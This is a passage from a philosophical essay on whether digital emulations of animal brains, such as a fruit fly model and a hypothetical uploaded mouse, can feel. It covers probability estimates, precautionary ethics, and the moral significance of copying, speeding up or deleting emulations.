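Passing the tests can still remove doubts about the copy's accuracy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that mice feel, a 50% chance that a particular emulation is faithful, and a 20% chance that a faithful copy of a feeling animal would feel too. Ignoring the chance that an inaccurate copy feels something, their estimate that the emulated mouse feels something is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9.5%. If the tests convince them that the copy is faithful, the estimate doubles to 19%. No further test of the same kind can raise it, because the remaining doubt is almost entirely about whether the right computation is enough for feeling. If the copy fails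 an important test, the estimate should usually fall.

Even if the emulation could talk, its words would not help much in showing whether it feels anything. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* imagines a digital copy of Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory. The copy would insist that he was conscious, for the same reasons that the real Tononi does. When he learned that his brain was a simulation, he would have to give up either his certainty that he was conscious or his belief that simulations can't be. The real Tononi would have to say that his double was a zombie, a being that acts as if it were conscious but feels nothing. This position is harsh but consistent, because the theory also predicts that the double would protest.

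### McClelland's case for agnosticism

McClelland concludes that we should not give a verdict either way. He discusses a future AI that works on the same principles as today's and has every feature on the list of 14 indicators that Butlin and colleagues drew up. He argues:

1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that tells us why a process comes with experience instead of happening without any.
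2. Without a deep explanation, we can't justify a verdict on whether such an AI is conscious.
3. So we can't justify a verdict.

McClelland illustrates this with an experiment in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. According to global workspace theory, they see the players but not the gorilla because only information about the players reaches the workspace. The theory doesn't explain why information in a workspace should be experienced at all. The experiments behind it all involved living people or animals, so they would have come out the same whether a workspace is sufficient for consciousness or produces it only in a living thing.

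He calls this limit an "epistemic wall". He accepts that scientists can estimate how likely it is that an octopus is conscious, since it is an organism too. In his view, functionalists and biological naturalists both take a leap of faith when they extend what they know about organisms to computers. He thinks the evidence doesn't bear on whether a computer is conscious, not that it is evenly balanced and makes the chance 50%. He also asks whether, if worms and larval flies are conscious, we should infer that emulations of them are too. His argument suggests that we couldn't tell, however faithful the emulations were.

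McClelland thinks that if somebody found a deep explanation of consciousness, we could check whether a machine met its conditions, but he sees little reason to expect such an explanation. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that science can never settle the question, because only the one who has an experience can access it.

One common reply appeals to consistency. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) imagines an AI that no observation could distinguish from a person. We judge that other people are conscious from what we can observe of them. If we refuse to make the same judgement about the AI because of something hidden, the reply goes, we undermine our reasons for believing in any mind except our own. But we can observe that an emulated mouse is a program on a computer and not a living animal. Each of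 us knows from our own case that a living brain can be conscious, so someone can doubt that the program is conscious without doubting that other people are.

McClelland allows scientists to estimate the probability that an octopus is conscious, even though its brain evolved separately from ours and is organised very differently, and we have no deep explanation that tells us these differences don't matter. A perfect emulation of a human brain would be made of different material from ours, but its organisation would be far closer to ours than an octopus's is. If McClelland thinks we can reason about the octopus but not the emulation, he needs to show why being alive matters more than being organised in the same way. He could correctly answer that every being we know to be conscious has both features, so we can't separate them. That is a reason to be less confident about the emulation, but we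 can still estimate the probability that it is conscious.

McClelland also requires verdicts about AI to rest only on scientific evidence. This excludes Chalmers's argument about gradually replacing neurons, because it is a thought experiment. Someone who finds that argument fairly persuasive has a reason to think a faithful emulated mouse might well feel something, even without experimental support. McClelland is probably right that no test available now can tell us whether computation is enough. But some estimates can still be better than others, and people who have to decide what to do with an emulated mouse will need at least a rough one.

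## How should people act when they cannot tell whether it feels?

Michael Andregg has said that Eon takes seriously the possibility that its fly experiences something (Prisco, 2026, *El cerebro de una mosca recreado en un ordenador*). Taking it seriously could mean giving the fly a more pleasant virtual room or never running the program again. To choose, people need a rough estimate of how likely the fly is to feel anything and a rule for what they should do at that likelihood.

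### Multiplying three chances

The chance that a copy feels something is the product of three chances:

P(animal feels) × P(computation is enough | animal feels) × P(copy keeps what matters | both)

where the vertical bar means "given that" and "what matters" is whatever the feeling depends on. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so that nobody counts the same doubt twice. Someone who thinks a fly's brain is too simple for feeling should put that doubt into the first number only. The second number starts from the assumption that flies do feel.

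The table shows this calculation for three imaginary people: a sceptic who leans towards biological naturalism, someone undecided, and a confident functionalist. The fly is a model like Eon's, and the mouse is a future emulation that has passed every available test of accuracy. All the percentages are invented.

| | Animal feels | Computation is enough | Copy keeps what matters | Copy feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
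| Today's fly, sceptic | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Today's fly, undecided | 40% | 30% | 1% | about 1 in 830 |
| Today's fly, functionalist | 80% | 80% | 5% | about 1 in 31 |
| Faithful mouse, sceptic | 90% | 5% | 50% | about 1 in 44 |
| Faithful mouse, undecided | 95% | 30% | 90% | about 1 in 4 |
| Faithful mouse, functionalist | 99% | 80% | 95% | about 3 in 4 |

The third column is low for the fly even if computation is enough, because the model omits so much of what happens in a living fly. Mineault would put the fly's value at or near zero. For the mouse, nearly all the disagreement is about whether computation is enough. The sceptic's estimate for the mouse is close to the functionalist's estimate for the fly, so if a functionalist has reason to be slightly worried about today's fly, a sceptic will have about as much reason to worry when somebody builds the mouse.

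People torn between views like these should average the final answers, not the percentages in each column. Someone who thinks the sceptic and the functionalist are equally likely to be right about the fly should arrive at about 1 in 62. Averaging each column first and then multiplying would give about 1 in 205, which is too low because it mixes one person's doubts with the other's. Even someone who gives the functionalist only a 5% chance of being right should put the fly at about 1 in 600. *From cacophony to hierarchy* similarly advises researchers to spread their confidence over several levels of detail instead of committing to one, and treats McClelland's agnosticism as a version of that advice.

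The sceptic's estimate of 1 in 200,000 is hard to defend because it requires having almost no doubt about one's own theory of consciousness, and nobody has good grounds for that much confidence. The multiplication also leaves out the chance that a trained network attached to the copy produces feelings, which could easily be larger than 1 in 200,000.

### What experts think

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computers that might have experiences. Eighteen studied digital minds, 18 worked in AI research or policy, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The rest were seven professional forecasters and four people who claimed no particular expertise.

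Survey respondents thought brain emulations more likely than other AI systems to be capable of experience. Their median estimate was 88% that some brain simulation could in principle have experiences, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as chatbots. The usual reason was that an emulation would copy the workings of a brain that is already conscious. But when asked what kind of digital mind would come first, their median estimates were 50% for machine learning and 15% for brain simulation. Several pointed out that earlier brain simulation projects had missed their goals and that most of the money now goes to machine learning.

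The 88% figure should not be put straight into the second column of the table. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also asked whether *some* brain simulation could have experiences, which is easier to accept than the claim that a copy of any feeling animal would. The survey defined a digital mind as one with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so respondents had little reason to consider flies.

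Bradley and Saad cite two other surveys with less one-sided results. In 2020, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness researchers, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. These figures are counts of opinions, not probabilities, and the respondents have no special test for consciousness. Still, the figures make the undecided person's 30% look cautious and the sceptic's 5% look like a minority view.

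### A model with 206 indicators

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to calculate such probabilities from evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts with 206 indicators, such as whether a system consists of carbon compounds, represents itself, or can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each one. These estimates raise or lower the probability that it has each of 20 broader features, such as intelligence. The model then applies 13 "stances", from scientific theories to general outlooks like "it is conscious if it seems like a person". Each stance weights the features differently and produces its own probability that the system is conscious, and the model averages these probabilities.

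The model started with a one-in-six probability that each system was conscious. Its final estimates were 85% for humans, 47% for chickens, 8% for the leading chatbots of 2024 and 0.6% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out keywords and replied with stock phrases. When the team gave more weight to the stances that 13 consciousness experts found most plausible, the estimate for chickens rose to 49% and the others did not change.

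Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that chickens have a 50% chance of being conscious, because the starting probability of one in six was largely arbitrary. They are more confident in how far the evidence moves the estimate. For chickens, it multiplies the odds by about 4.6, so odds of 1 to 5 become nearly even. Someone who started at 50% would end up at about 82%. For the 2024 chatbots, the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.43, which counts against consciousness, but not strongly. Only two experts filled in the survey on chickens, so the data are thin.

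The team has not yet applied the model to insects or brain emulations, though it hopes to. Chickens scored best, and chatbots worst, on the stances that emphasise similarity to living things and control of a body. An emulated mouse would be an awkward case because it would have a mouse's organisation and control a simulated body, but would not be made of carbon.

It would also expose a weakness in the method. The model treats most indicators as separate pieces of evidence, although Shiller and colleagues admit that many have a common cause. They compare the danger to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. If an emulated mouse learns, plays and guards its wounds, these behaviors are largely the same evidence repeated. They all show that the emulation is accurate, but not whether computation is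 enough for consciousness.

### Which mistake is worse?

Birch opens his book with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she slept and woke but did not respond to anyone. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she said it had been frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of the suction.

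Birch argues that it is worse to treat a feeling being as if it felt nothing than to take precautions for something that feels nothing. People who make the first mistake tend to do terrible things to the being, while unnecessary precautions waste time and money, a harm that is usually smaller and easier to control.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), a review of Birch's book and two others, replies that Bainbridge's case needs no special principle of caution. Her doctors could have multiplied the chance that she was conscious by how much she would suffer if she was, and this expected suffering would have far outweighed the drawbacks of sedating her. This is ordinary expected value reasoning, by which people should give up one unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is ten. A rule is precautionary in a stricter sense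 only if people following it would sometimes give up more than the expected loss, such as ten units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500.

Suppose an experiment would cause an emulated mouse 100 units of suffering if it feels, and the chance that it feels is one in four. Someone using expected value reasoning would cancel the experiment if it is worth less than 25 units, while someone following a strict precautionary rule might cancel it even if it is worth 40. Birch does not say clearly which approach he intends.

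Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that John Stuart Mill was in effect cautious about restricting liberty, since he wanted society to restrict people only when it had good enough reason to think they were harming someone. Birch instead puts the burden of proof on the person who risks causing suffering. Mill's approach seems better for the hobbyist whose virtual fly plays *Doom*, because the chance of harm is tiny and the fly's suffering would probably be slight. His approach is harder to defend for a laboratory that injures a faithfully uploaded mouse.

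### Sandberg, Sebo and Birch

Sandberg proposes the simplest rule, which is to assume that a copy may have whatever mental properties the original has, and to judge its treatment by analogy with the treatment of the original. A researcher who would give a living mouse an anaesthetic before cutting it should therefore give the emulated mouse a virtual one. The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability that the emulation is conscious, and people already know a good deal about what hurts mice.

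The rule works best for the faithfully emulated mouse. Under it, Eon's fly, with a 1 in 830 chance of feeling, would get the same treatment as a living fly, with a 40% chance. The rule also offers little guidance for a copy that differs from the original. If a badly chosen setting made an emulated mouse feel pain at every touch, treating it like a healthy living mouse would be cruel.

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserves some consideration. He says we could either give the being weight in proportion to that chance, so that a one-in-four chance of suffering counts a quarter as much as certain suffering, or assume for practical purposes that it does matter. Sebo does not choose between these options, though the second is closer to one of his chapter titles, "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume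 You Do".

This rule requires a threshold below which a chance is negligible. Bradley and Saad report that Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long used 1 in 1,000 for AI systems, which is higher than the thresholds philosophers generally propose. The undecided person's estimate for today's fly just passes it, but would fall short if that person put the chance that the copy keeps what matters at 0.8% instead of 1%. Nobody can estimate that number so finely, so it would be strange if much depended on the difference. Under the first version of Sebo's rule, the change would make little difference, because the fly's suffering would count for about a thousandth of what certain suffering would. Under the second version, the same change would take the fly from full consideration to none.

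Birch's basic principle, which uses no numerical threshold, is that people should not cause gratuitous suffering, including through recklessness or neglect. Anyone whose decisions might make a sentience candidate suffer has to consider what precautions would be proportionate. Today's fly model doesn't show the behaviour that made living flies candidates, but a faithfully uploaded mouse would be a candidate.

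He wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to decide what is proportionate. Suppose someone proposes requiring laboratories to stop an emulation whenever its activity resembles that of a mouse in severe pain. The panel would ask whether the rule is acceptable in principle, whether it would reduce the risk enough, whether a less burdensome rule would do, and whether the proposed rule is consistent with how society handles similar risks, such as those to living mice.

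Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the panels Birch suggests would work. With 150 to 450 people, they would be too large for everyone to speak and reply in a reasonable time. The science is difficult, and whoever draws up the list of options has much of the power. Panels would also have to meet again whenever important evidence appeared. Above all, their members would be human, and humans tend to protect human interests. If panels represented species by their numbers, likelihood of sentience and capacity for it, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every one representing people, assuming a 10% chance that insects have a millionth of a human's sentience.

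These problems are real, but less serious for emulated mice than for insects in general. Few people depend on emulated mice for food or a living, so a panel would have less to protect. Citizens also already have views about experiments on living mice, and would only have to decide how far those views apply to emulated ones. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that the obvious alternatives to panels, such as leaving everything to politicians or scientists, aren't attractive either.

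Birch also argues that regulation of artificial sentience should go further than today's technology would justify, to cover where the technology could credibly go. He calls this the run-ahead principle. He proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one. Licensed companies would have to follow a code of practice and be open about their work. Eon's fly would hardly justify such a scheme, but the mouse that Eon plans to emulate might. Even if that mouse is decades away, writing a code now would take little effort, and agreeing on one would be harder after a company had spent a billion dollars on the mouse.

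### Leaving the mouse unmade

Schwitzgebel has also advised developers, more drastically, not to create beings whose moral status is doubtful. Then nobody would have to choose between possibly wronging such a being and possibly making needless sacrifices for it.

Bradley and Saad come close to this view when they discuss Emma, the imaginary human emulation. They accept that science may never conclusively rule out theories on which only living things are conscious. But they think it would be reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They also think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. Even 1% is a far higher risk of serious harm than the public would accept from an airline or a drinks manufacturer. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until someone has resolved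 the ethical problems.

Their 1% floor is plausible for a faithfully uploaded mouse too, although a mouse's interests are probably smaller. Keeping the undecided person's other figures, someone would have to be almost 99% sure that computation is not enough for consciousness to put the mouse's chance of being conscious below 1%. Even Seth does not claim to have a conclusive argument for that view. A convinced biological naturalist may still feel that sure, but other people have little reason to.

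One answer to Bradley and Saad is that an emulation could have a good life overall. A mouse could have endless virtual cheese between experiments. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel, who replies to this kind of bargain that he can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. They also doubt that companies would pay for the good life, since most shoppers buy cheaper meat from animals that didn't have one. The comparison with a colleague is less convincing for mice, which can't make or break agreements. Many people think it acceptable to keep a happy pet that sometimes has painful visits to the vet, but unlike a pain experiment, those visits are for the animal's own sake.

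A company might also say that if it holds back, a less careful rival will build the emulation first. Bradley and Saad answer that this excuse is partly self-fulfilling, because companies race only if each expects the others to.

The biggest problem with Schwitzgebel's advice is that the doubt about emulated mice may never go away, since no available test can show that computation is enough for consciousness. A rule against creating beings that may or may not be conscious could therefore turn a pause into a permanent ban, and researchers would lose whatever emulated brains could teach them about disease. The people Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided, but leaned slightly towards a ban on creating digital minds until 2040. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a ban would delay the first digital minds until more was at stake.

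A limited version of the advice seems easier to defend. Researchers could avoid emulating a whole mouse as long as they can answer the same scientific questions with models of single brain regions, which are much less likely to feel anything.

### Ten million ants

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's main objection is that rules like Sebo's and Birch's may demand far more than Sebo and Birch want. They combine two claims that many people find reasonable: that we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so together they would matter as much as 10 trillion people, more than 1,000 times the human population. Looking after insects might then be humanity's most important task.

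They also imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Nearly everyone would save the neighbour. To see what the rules imply, we need a welfare weight for each species, meaning how much one animal's possible suffering and happiness count compared with one person's. The number of animals that counts for as much as one person is then

1 / (chance that the animal feels × welfare weight)

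The table gives an insect one-millionth of a person's moral weight, a figure from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, and a mouse one-hundredth, a figure invented for the table. The last column instead gives every being that feels the same weight as a person, a view Sebo thinks might be correct. The chances that the two emulated animals feel are the undecided person's estimates.

| | Chance it feels | Number equal to one person, with welfare weights | Number equal to one person, with equal weights |
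|---|---|---|---|
| Living ant | 10% | 10 million | 10 |
| Today's fly model | 0.12% | about 830 million | about 830 |
| Faithful emulated mouse | 26% | about 390 | about 4 |

If there is a 10% chance that ants feel, the ten million ants count exactly as much as the neighbour. By this arithmetic, anyone who puts the chance at 40% should save the ants and let the neighbour die. By the same arithmetic, a firefighter in a burning data centre who could save either one technician or a server running 400 faithful mouse emulations should save the server, if each running copy counts as a separate animal.

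The welfare weights matter more than the probabilities. The sceptic and the functionalist differ by a factor of thousands in how likely they think it is that today's fly feels, but the choice of weight changes the result by a factor of a million. Nobody knows how to measure these weights. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong assumed one-millionth to make their argument, and even an expert on insect brains could not say whether it should be a thousandth or a billionth.

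One reply is that people have special duties to those close to them. Sebo says we may also give some priority to those we know how to help, and that humanity must look after itself before it can look after others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that these are practical reasons, which could change. These reasons also do not explain why it would be wrong to save the ants when the person on the track is a stranger from another country and the ants live in your garden.

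Another reply is that humans take priority because their mental lives are richer. That would explain why flies and mice count for little. But by the same reasoning, a future AI with an even richer mental life might take priority over humans, and few people who use the argument would accept that. Some people instead deny that small harms to many beings add up to a large one. On that view, no number of flies could outweigh a person, but its defenders have to explain why ten human deaths are worse than one.

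For emulated animals, the best reply is that causing harm is morally different from failing to prevent it. Birch's principles forbid causing needless suffering but don't require anyone to sacrifice a neighbour to save ants. This distinction doesn't matter in some moral theories, including standard utilitarianism, and it helps little with the many insects that people kill in farming and building. But if an emulated mouse suffers, it is because somebody built and ran it. People can avoid causing that suffering by not running the experiment, which doesn't require anyone to die.

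The sacrifice problem becomes pressing only if people create huge numbers of emulated animals and then have to choose between them and human beings. If a billion of them existed, anyone who used the table would have to treat every power cut as a moral emergency. This is a good reason to take Schwitzgebel's earlier advice seriously, at least about creating them in bulk.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity deserves less priority than it gets, while the other would rather change any principle that leads to that conclusion. The second response seems more reasonable for now. We are surer that letting the technician burn would be wrong than we are of any welfare weight for a mouse, or of the assumption that such weights can be added up. The mice may still matter morally even if we reject the sum.

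### The price of too much concern

Caution on behalf of things that feel nothing can also do harm. Shiller and colleagues warn that people may give AI systems unwarranted consideration at the expense of humans or other animals. With emulated animals, living animals would be the most obvious losers. On the undecided person's figures, a living fly is more than 300 times as likely to feel as today's fly model. If sparing either of them the same harm costs the same, the money can be expected to do over 300 times as much good when spent on the living fly. For the mouse, the ratio is only between three and four.

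Too much concern for emulations could also stop them from replacing animals in experiments. If a laboratory must injure either a living mouse or a faithful emulation, it should choose the emulation, because there is a good chance that this will hurt no one. Under Sandberg's rule, taken literally, the two count equally, so the laboratory has no reason to switch.

Some precautions require almost no sacrifice. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, writes that the fly demonstrations left him with "a nagging feeling of wrongness", although he thinks the virtual fly is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* insists that no conscious fly is trapped in the computer, but notes that people could have put their copy in a virtual garden and chose to send it into battle. At odds of 1 in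 830, nobody owes today's fly much more than small precautions. For example, a hobbyist who would enjoy a game just as much without a punishment signal might as well leave it out.

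## If an emulated animal is copied, sped up or deleted, what is gained or lost?

Suppose an emulated mouse does feel, and its pain is as bad as a living mouse's. People could do things to it that nobody can do to a living mouse. They could save a file recording the voltage of every model neuron, the strength of every synapse, and the state of the virtual body and room. Anyone who loaded the file could restart the mouse from that moment, on one computer or a thousand. People could also pause the mouse, run it faster or slower than a living one, or delete it.

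Pausing is the easiest of these to judge, because nothing in the model changes during a pause. An emulated mouse paused overnight would notice no gap, whereas a living mouse would wake from a night under anaesthetic older and hungrier. A pause could harm the emulated mouse only if it never ended, which for the mouse would be the same as deletion. Copying is harder to judge, because philosophers disagree about whether a second copy of a pain is a second pain.

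### One pain or two?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two computers that run the same conscious program, including its virtual surroundings, from the same starting point and go through exactly the same states. He defends Duplication, the view that this produces two experiences that feel exactly alike, against Unification, the view that it produces only one experience, which occurs in two places. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also say that two runs contain "twice as much" experience as one.

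Bostrom's main argument against Unification, the view that identical brain states produce only one experience, is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason not to copy it. Whether torturing someone caused any pain would also depend on whether an exact duplicate of their brain state existed elsewhere. Bostrom thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain.

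He also argues that Unification would undermine the evidence we get from measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will get 3.1 degrees from faulty readings, but we can trust our own result because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. Unification counts each kind of experience only once, so the right answers would no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

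An infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication, which weakens the ethical argument. If infinitely many mice are already in pain, one more doesn't make the total any larger. But the argument doesn't depend on the universe being infinite. It is hard to believe that hurting a mouse in London does no harm just because a computer in Tokyo has already gone through the same states.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends the opposite view in *One Self* (1990), where he compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel, and if someone burns one copy, the novel is still there. He also imagines a scientist swapping two identical brains at opposite ends of a table, a quarter at a time. No single swap seems to move you to the other end, yet after the last one all your brain tissue is there. Zuboff concludes that you were having one experience in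 both places all along. Bostrom answers that there were two experiences throughout, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places or only exchanged their material.

A pain happens at a particular time, so it seems natural to count pains the way we count performances of a play. If two theatres stage *Hamlet* on the same night, they put on one play but give two performances.

Functionalists have a more serious reason to consider Unification. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent points out that if only information processing matters, it is unclear why the number of physical systems doing it should matter. It can even be unclear how many there are, since we could think of each wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side.

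Bostrom had considered a similar case, in which he imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise, first only in thought and then with a sheet of insulation. Before the insulation goes in, if one half of a wire is blocked, the current flows through the other half. Afterwards, each half of the computer can keep running separately if something disturbs the other, and Bostrom thinks this is when one mind becomes two.

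If the insulation leaks, so that signals sometimes cross, he thinks there may be a fractional amount of experience, such as 1.78 copies of the same pain. A single computer with unreliable parts might produce 0.85 of a copy. The pain would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one mouse suffers than when two do. Sceptics could use this idea as a new reply to Chalmers's argument about Joe, whose neurons a surgeon gradually replaces with chips. The amount of Joe's experience could shrink without its quality changing, so Joe would never be wrong about how it felt.

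### A painful trial run 1,000 times

Suppose researchers save an emulated mouse just before a ten-minute trial in which its injured paw hurts throughout, then load the file and run the trial 1,000 times. If the program starts from the same state and uses the same sequence of random numbers, every run is identical. The computer still calculates each neuron's response again in every run, rather than playing back a recording.

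On Duplication, the mice suffer for 10,000 minutes in total, or nearly a week. On Unification, there are only ten minutes of pain.

Kent also discusses two views about how much repeated experiences matter, rather than how many there are. He calls them "replication futility", the view that identical repeats add no value, and "replication inferiority", the view that they add less value than new lives would. He gives no formula for replication inferiority, but if the second run counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total would be about 75 minutes.

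Now suppose the researchers use different random numbers in each run, because real brains are noisy. One mouse licks its paw a moment earlier, and another turns left instead of right.

| View | Minutes that count, identical runs | Minutes that count, slightly different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unification | 10 | Up to 10,000 |
| Repeats add nothing | 10 | Slightly over 10, if the differences stay small |
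| Repeats add less | Between 10 and 10,000 | About the same as for identical runs |

Under Unification, the total depends on when the experiences diverge. If all the mice felt exactly the same for the first two minutes and differed after that, the total would be 2 + 1,000 × 8, or 8,002 minutes. The researchers could reduce this to ten minutes just by using the same random numbers every time, although each mouse would seem to be in as much pain as before.

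Kent avoids this jump by arguing that nearly identical lives should have nearly the same combined value as identical ones. But he sees that the principle might also apply to living animals, and asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's. A thousand living mice from one inbred strain, with the same injury and the same kind of cage, might feel very similar pain, but few people would say that the thousandth mouse's pain matters less because of that.

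Kent was writing about good human lives, where his view is more attractive. Creating a billion different people does seem better than creating a billion identical copies of one person, partly because variety is valuable. But variety doesn't make pain better or worse for the mouse that feels it, so Duplication seems more plausible for the painful trial. Even someone who gives Duplication only a 10% chance, and Unification 90%, should expect about 1,000 minutes of pain from the identical runs.

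Researchers have little reason to repeat an identical run, because the first one shows them exactly what will happen. They might repeat it to check for hardware faults, or another laboratory might do so to confirm the result. They would have more use for large numbers of slightly different runs, which show how much the result varies. Duplication and Unification give similar totals for those runs.

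### Running the mouse faster

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. They hold that the amount of well-being in such a life depends on subjective time, or how long the life lasts for the one living it.

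At 100 times natural speed, the ten-minute trial would take six seconds. At 1/120 of natural speed, the speed of Fudan University's simulation, it would take 20 hours. If suffering should be measured in subjective time, and subjective time scales with the emulation's speed, the mouse suffers for ten minutes in both cases.

In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2025) doubts that subjective time is what matters for welfare, arguing that nobody has explained what subjective duration consists of in a way that makes this plausible. If clock time mattered instead, researchers could make the trial much less bad by running it on a faster computer. A reader of Mogensen's online summary replied with the case of two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. It is hard to see why the slower brain should suffer twice as much.

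Pausing gives another reason to doubt that laboratory time is the right measure of pain. If it were, pausing the trial overnight would seem to add a night of pain. One could reply that only time spent computing counts, but slowing a processor's clock mostly lengthens the waits between its steps, so a slow run is much like a run with many tiny pauses.

The processor's clock speed doesn't determine how much time the mouse experiences either. Programmers might switch to a chip twice as fast and use the extra speed to update each neuron every 0.05 milliseconds instead of every 0.1. The computer would do twice as much work for each second of the mouse's life, but the mouse would live no faster. A better measure would be the number of seconds of a living mouse's brain activity that the emulation goes through.

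The virtual world's speed matters too. If programmers ran the brain ten times faster but left the virtual room at its old speed, a shock that lasted ten seconds in the room would last 100 seconds for the brain.

Even among living animals, a second may feel longer to some than to others. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience* mentions that some birds and insects can see flicker in a light that looks steady to people. That might mean time passes more slowly for them, or only that they have faster vision. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* estimates a 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally. If so, ten minutes of pain might feel longer or shorter to a mouse than to a person, regardless of the computer an emulated mouse runs on.

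### Deleting a mouse that has no plans

Deleting an emulated mouse need not cause it pain. Whether deletion still harms the mouse depends on what is bad about a painless death, which philosophers have long debated for farm animals and pets.

Some think death is bad mainly because it defeats our plans and our wish to go on living. A mouse probably has no such wish, so on this view painless deletion takes away nothing it cares about. The usual objection is that newborn babies have no plans either, yet most people think death is a terrible loss for a baby.

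On the main rival account, death is bad because it deprives us of the good life we would otherwise have had. Death is therefore bad for mice too, since they can enjoy food and company without planning for them. Jeff McMahan accepts part of this account but gives less weight to an animal's future when memory, anticipation and character connect the animal to it only weakly. On his view, a mouse would lose something by dying, but much less than a person who lost equally good years.

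An emulated mouse could lose far more time by being deleted than a living mouse loses by dying, because an emulation need not age. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that could live for a very long time but are soon erased by their owners to make room for newer versions. They suggest that this might be a large deprivation, or unfair if others live out long lives. But the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise, so deleting a mouse that the laboratory was never going to run again takes away very little.

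Peter Singer has argued that when an animal has no sense of its own future, creating another with an equally good life can make up for killing it painlessly. Many people find this callous, since the new animal's pleasures do not benefit the one that died. The argument is harder to dismiss for emulated animals, because the replacement can have the same memories and habits as the original.

*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) raises the question of whether deleting one copy matters if millions remain. Deleting one of two identical emulated mice doesn't erase any memory or habit from the world. If Duplication is true, there may still be a loss, because only one mouse will have a future instead of two. Once the mice have lived apart for a month, deleting one also destroys whatever only that mouse has learned. But deleting a mouse is a kindness if its future would be mostly painful.

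### What a backup can repair

A backup makes some deaths reversible. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who dies in a parachuting accident in August. Engineers restore her from a copy made in March. She has lost five months, which seems more like amnesia than death. If her last backup dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel concludes that death could become a matter of degree.

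Restoring the mouse from the file saved before the painful trial would remove its injury, its fear of the room and any lasting sensitivity. That would benefit the mouse, because those effects could have kept hurting it for weeks. But the restoration wouldn't undo the ten minutes of pain. A surgeon who operated without an anaesthetic and then gave the patient a drug to erase the memory would still have hurt the patient.

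Backups also make it easier to repeat a harm. A living mouse put through a painful trial 1,000 times might get used to it, fall ill or die, and researchers would see the damage. An emulated mouse restored from a backup before each trial is healthy every time and has no memory of earlier trials, so it doesn't dread the next one but can't get used to the pain either.

Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, preferably including the full state of each run when it ends. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of a system's running costs on storage might be reasonable. People could then revive the systems if they later decided they owed them something. A mouse would feel nothing while stored, but if researchers saved it mid-trial, it would wake up in pain.

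### How many could there be?

According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries that copying and high speeds could enormously increase artificial suffering. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could soon outnumber people, because anyone with the hardware can copy one far faster than people can raise a child.

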